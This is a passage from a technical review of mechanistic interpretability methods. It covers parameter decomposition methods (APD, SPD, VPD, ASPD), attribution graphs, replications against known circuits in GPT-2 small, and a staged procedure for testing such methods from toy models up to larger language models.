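Several of the same researchers then turned from activations to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training pushes the components to be simple and requires that only a few are needed for any one input. There can be more components than dimensions, so superposition is not an obstacle in principle.

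The first test of APD used a toy model of superposition, in which a network has to squeeze five features through a two-dimensional layer and reconstruct them. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the right answer is known. PCA or a similar method could find at most two components. APD found all five, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns, although their lengths were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the lengths were 6.5% too short.

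The second toy model computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and the third spreads the same task over two MLPs. APD found a component for each function in both, but some components also partly computed a second function, more often in the third model. APD was also hard to tune. For the model with five features, Braun and colleagues had to change how they computed attributions, and that change didn't help elsewhere.

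In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced APD with a method called SPD. Every component in APD takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. APD also relies on gradient-based attributions, which can be poor estimates of a component's real effect. SPD instead splits each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction $v_c$ and writes a single direction $u_c$:

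$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Here $g_c$ is the estimated importance of subcomponent $c$ on the current input, from 0 to 1, and $m_c$ is a random multiplier. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. Training makes the importances as low as possible while requiring the network with random multipliers to reproduce the original outputs. A small network learns to predict the importances, so SPD doesn't need gradient attributions for this step.

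SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD couldn't handle. One was the superposition model with an extra matrix, and the other was a deeper version of the model with several MLPs. None of these models had attention, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey left language models for later work.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) added attention. It trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each input contains a special token twice, at a random position and at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the first occurrence. This task requires an induction head. SPD found the expected two-step circuit. Each query and key matrix used one subcomponent, as did the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it has to distinguish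 128 possible tokens.

The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, so a test of the outputs alone would have missed that its attention patterns differed, mainly in the first layer. The KL divergence between the two models' attention patterns (zero for identical patterns) was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second.

Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, but only for two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing a few of these in the first MLP made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and had little effect on the other. They also checked the edits on 100 synthetic facts. Two sentences use only a tiny part of GPT-2, and Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can add new computations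 to the unused parts. They added a loss to discourage this.

### Parameter decomposition on language models

In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the first paper to apply parameter decomposition to every layer of a language model. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on ordinary text. It is as wide as GPT-2 small and also uses GELU, but unlike GPT-2 small it uses RMSNorm and rotary positions. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the embedding or the unembedding.

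A method called VPD adds adversarial removals to SPD's random ones. For each input, an optimiser searches for the most damaging way to weaken the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant. This matters when two subcomponents cancel each other out. Removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does, so both should count as important.

About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were active at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of them. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

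| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with any importance raised the loss by 0.23. This exceeds the 0.1 allowed in the LIB test, but that test removed edges from one layer at a time, while this one simplified all 24 matrices at once.

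The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust to a search of that length, but they argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. It is still unclear how much robustness is enough, so it is hard to set a pass mark for this test.

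VPD initially beat transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLPs, at predicting text with few active parts. It had no clear lead once both kinds of method were trained for the same objectives, although it generalized better to tests it hadn't been trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for choosing gendered pronouns and closing brackets, and edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

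These results also bear on why LIB failed. The 24 matrices have a rank of at most 768 each, or 18,432 in total, so the 10,000 subcomponents in use are fewer than an ordinary set of axes would allow. This count alone doesn't support the idea that LIB had too few axes, although some matrices may still need more than 768, and a subcomponent isn't the same thing as a feature. The 205 active subcomponents per token fit the other explanation well, since a graph of everything the model ever uses would be much denser than a graph for one input.

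Larger models are a further challenge. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduces a method called ASPD and compares it with VPD on one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. ASPD links every weight component to an activation feature of the kind a sparse autoencoder would find, and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output. VPD learns mainly from the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

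To measure interpretability, Cao and colleagues gave a language model judge four texts that activate one component and one text that activates a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, the same rate as guessing. Adding the local training signal improved VPD's score, but it remained below ASPD's.

The developers made this comparison themselves, and it covers only one matrix, not a whole model. ASPD also drops VPD's requirement that components can be removed independently, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects. Its components may therefore be easier to read but less faithful to how the model computes.

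### Attribution graphs and known circuits

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, use a cross-layer transcoder with a very large number of features, few of which are active at once. Each graph shows how the active features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. Unlike LIB, this method allows more features than dimensions and doesn't need one graph for all inputs.

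*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 small. It used a task for which Hanna and colleagues had already found part of the circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In the known circuit, MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt.

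Goodfire trained the transcoder on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers. An average of 79 features were active at a time. The substitute's token accuracy was 59%, so it is far from a perfect copy. The graph includes error nodes for whatever the features do not reproduce.

The graph correctly showed information flowing from the year in the prompt to the final position. Goodfire then selected the features with the most influence on the ten highest-scoring answers and tested them on about 100 other years. The most influential feature for the answer 18 responded to later years in texts full of dates, even when one was in Roman numerals. However, it raised the scores of large numbers whatever the starting year. After 1790, for example, it still favoured 62. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and mainly favoured answers from 10 to 30.

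These features differ from the neurons in the known circuit, which follow the rule across many years. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, because a graph for 1711 will pick out features that are useful for 11, and the model could use other features for other years. Goodfire also chose the clearest features by hand. The replication therefore supports the broad route in the graph more strongly than it supports any claim that individual features compute "greater than".

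Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on another known circuit, the indirect object identification circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Without using labels from that circuit, ASPD found weight components for several of its steps. For example, components in a head that detects repeated names and in an induction head feed a later head that steers the model away from the repeated name. Known circuits are an imperfect check on a new method because people found them with other imperfect methods, but researchers still need a good explanation if the new method misses them.

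There is also a check that needs no data at all. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the directions one component writes line up with those another component reads:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the writing matrix, $R$ is the reading matrix, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. The score runs from 0 to 1, and its value for randomly oriented components is known exactly. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits. One group of connected heads contained all five induction heads, and removing it reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%.

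The full map takes 15 seconds to compute for GPT-2 small on a consumer GPU. It shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given input. If an attribution method reports a strong direct link between two heads whose score in the map is no better than chance, the researcher should recheck that link.

### A staged procedure

LIB went from a one-layer model without LayerNorm to GPT-2-style language models, and when this failed, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The jump was arguably reasonable, since 24 GPU-hours is not much computing, but not knowing the cause of the failure was a larger loss than the computing time. The stages below add one main difficulty at a time where possible.

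| Stage | Test model | What it adds | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 features in 10 dimensions | Superposition | The method can't separate the known features |
| 2 | Modular addition, at least five seeds | Attention and a learned algorithm | It does no better than PCA on most seeds |
| 3 | Addition with LayerNorm, with GELU, then with both | The parts of a GPT-2 block | The result disappears after one change |
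| 4 | Two-layer induction model | A circuit across layers | The output is right but a step inside is wrong |
| 5 | TinyStories-1M or a similar model | Natural text and many circuits | More data brings no useful gain over PCA |
| 6 | GPT-2 small | Greater width and partly known circuits | The method misses known heads, or its graph depends heavily on the prompt |
| 7 | One matrix of a larger model, then several | Current model sizes | Interpretability scores are no better than chance |

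Stopping here means returning to the last stage that worked and finding what caused the failure. A researcher should choose the pass marks before running each test, because after weeks of work it is easy to accept a slightly lower standard.

The superposition test comes first because it takes little computing and has a clear answer. Forty features are better than five because APD was more brittle on the smaller version. Braun and colleagues attribute this to strong interference between features in only two dimensions, so a failure there could be misleading. LIB would not have got past this stage. A researcher who wants to test whether language models need superposition, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, can skip this test but should record the assumption.

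At the second stage, LIB passed on the number of edges but beat PCA at finding single frequencies on only one of the five seeds. Its more consistent results on images were a fair reason to continue, but under the rule in the table, the single-frequency result required more seeds or a better method before the step to language.

The fourth stage should compare attention patterns and intermediate activations as well as outputs. In Christensen and Smith's induction model, the decomposition passed the output comparison even though the first layer attended differently.

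At the fifth stage, the researcher should run the method on increasing amounts of text, for example 500, 5,000 and 50,000 sequences. If the results are still improving at the largest size, a failure on a bigger model with less data will be weak evidence against the method. If they have levelled off and the graph is still dense, more computing is unlikely to help. Comparing graphs for single inputs with one for the whole dataset is also useful. A sparse graph for each input and a dense one overall would suggest that the method works but that the researcher is trying to fit too much into one graph.

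The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small are good first tests. Each needs many prompts, with different names or starting years, so that the graph doesn't just describe one example. For larger models, starting with one matrix keeps the computation manageable, as in the comparison by Cao and colleagues. But a good result on one matrix can't show that errors stay small when a method replaces every layer. That requires testing the whole model with both random and adversarial removals, and VPD has so far had such a test only on a four-layer model.
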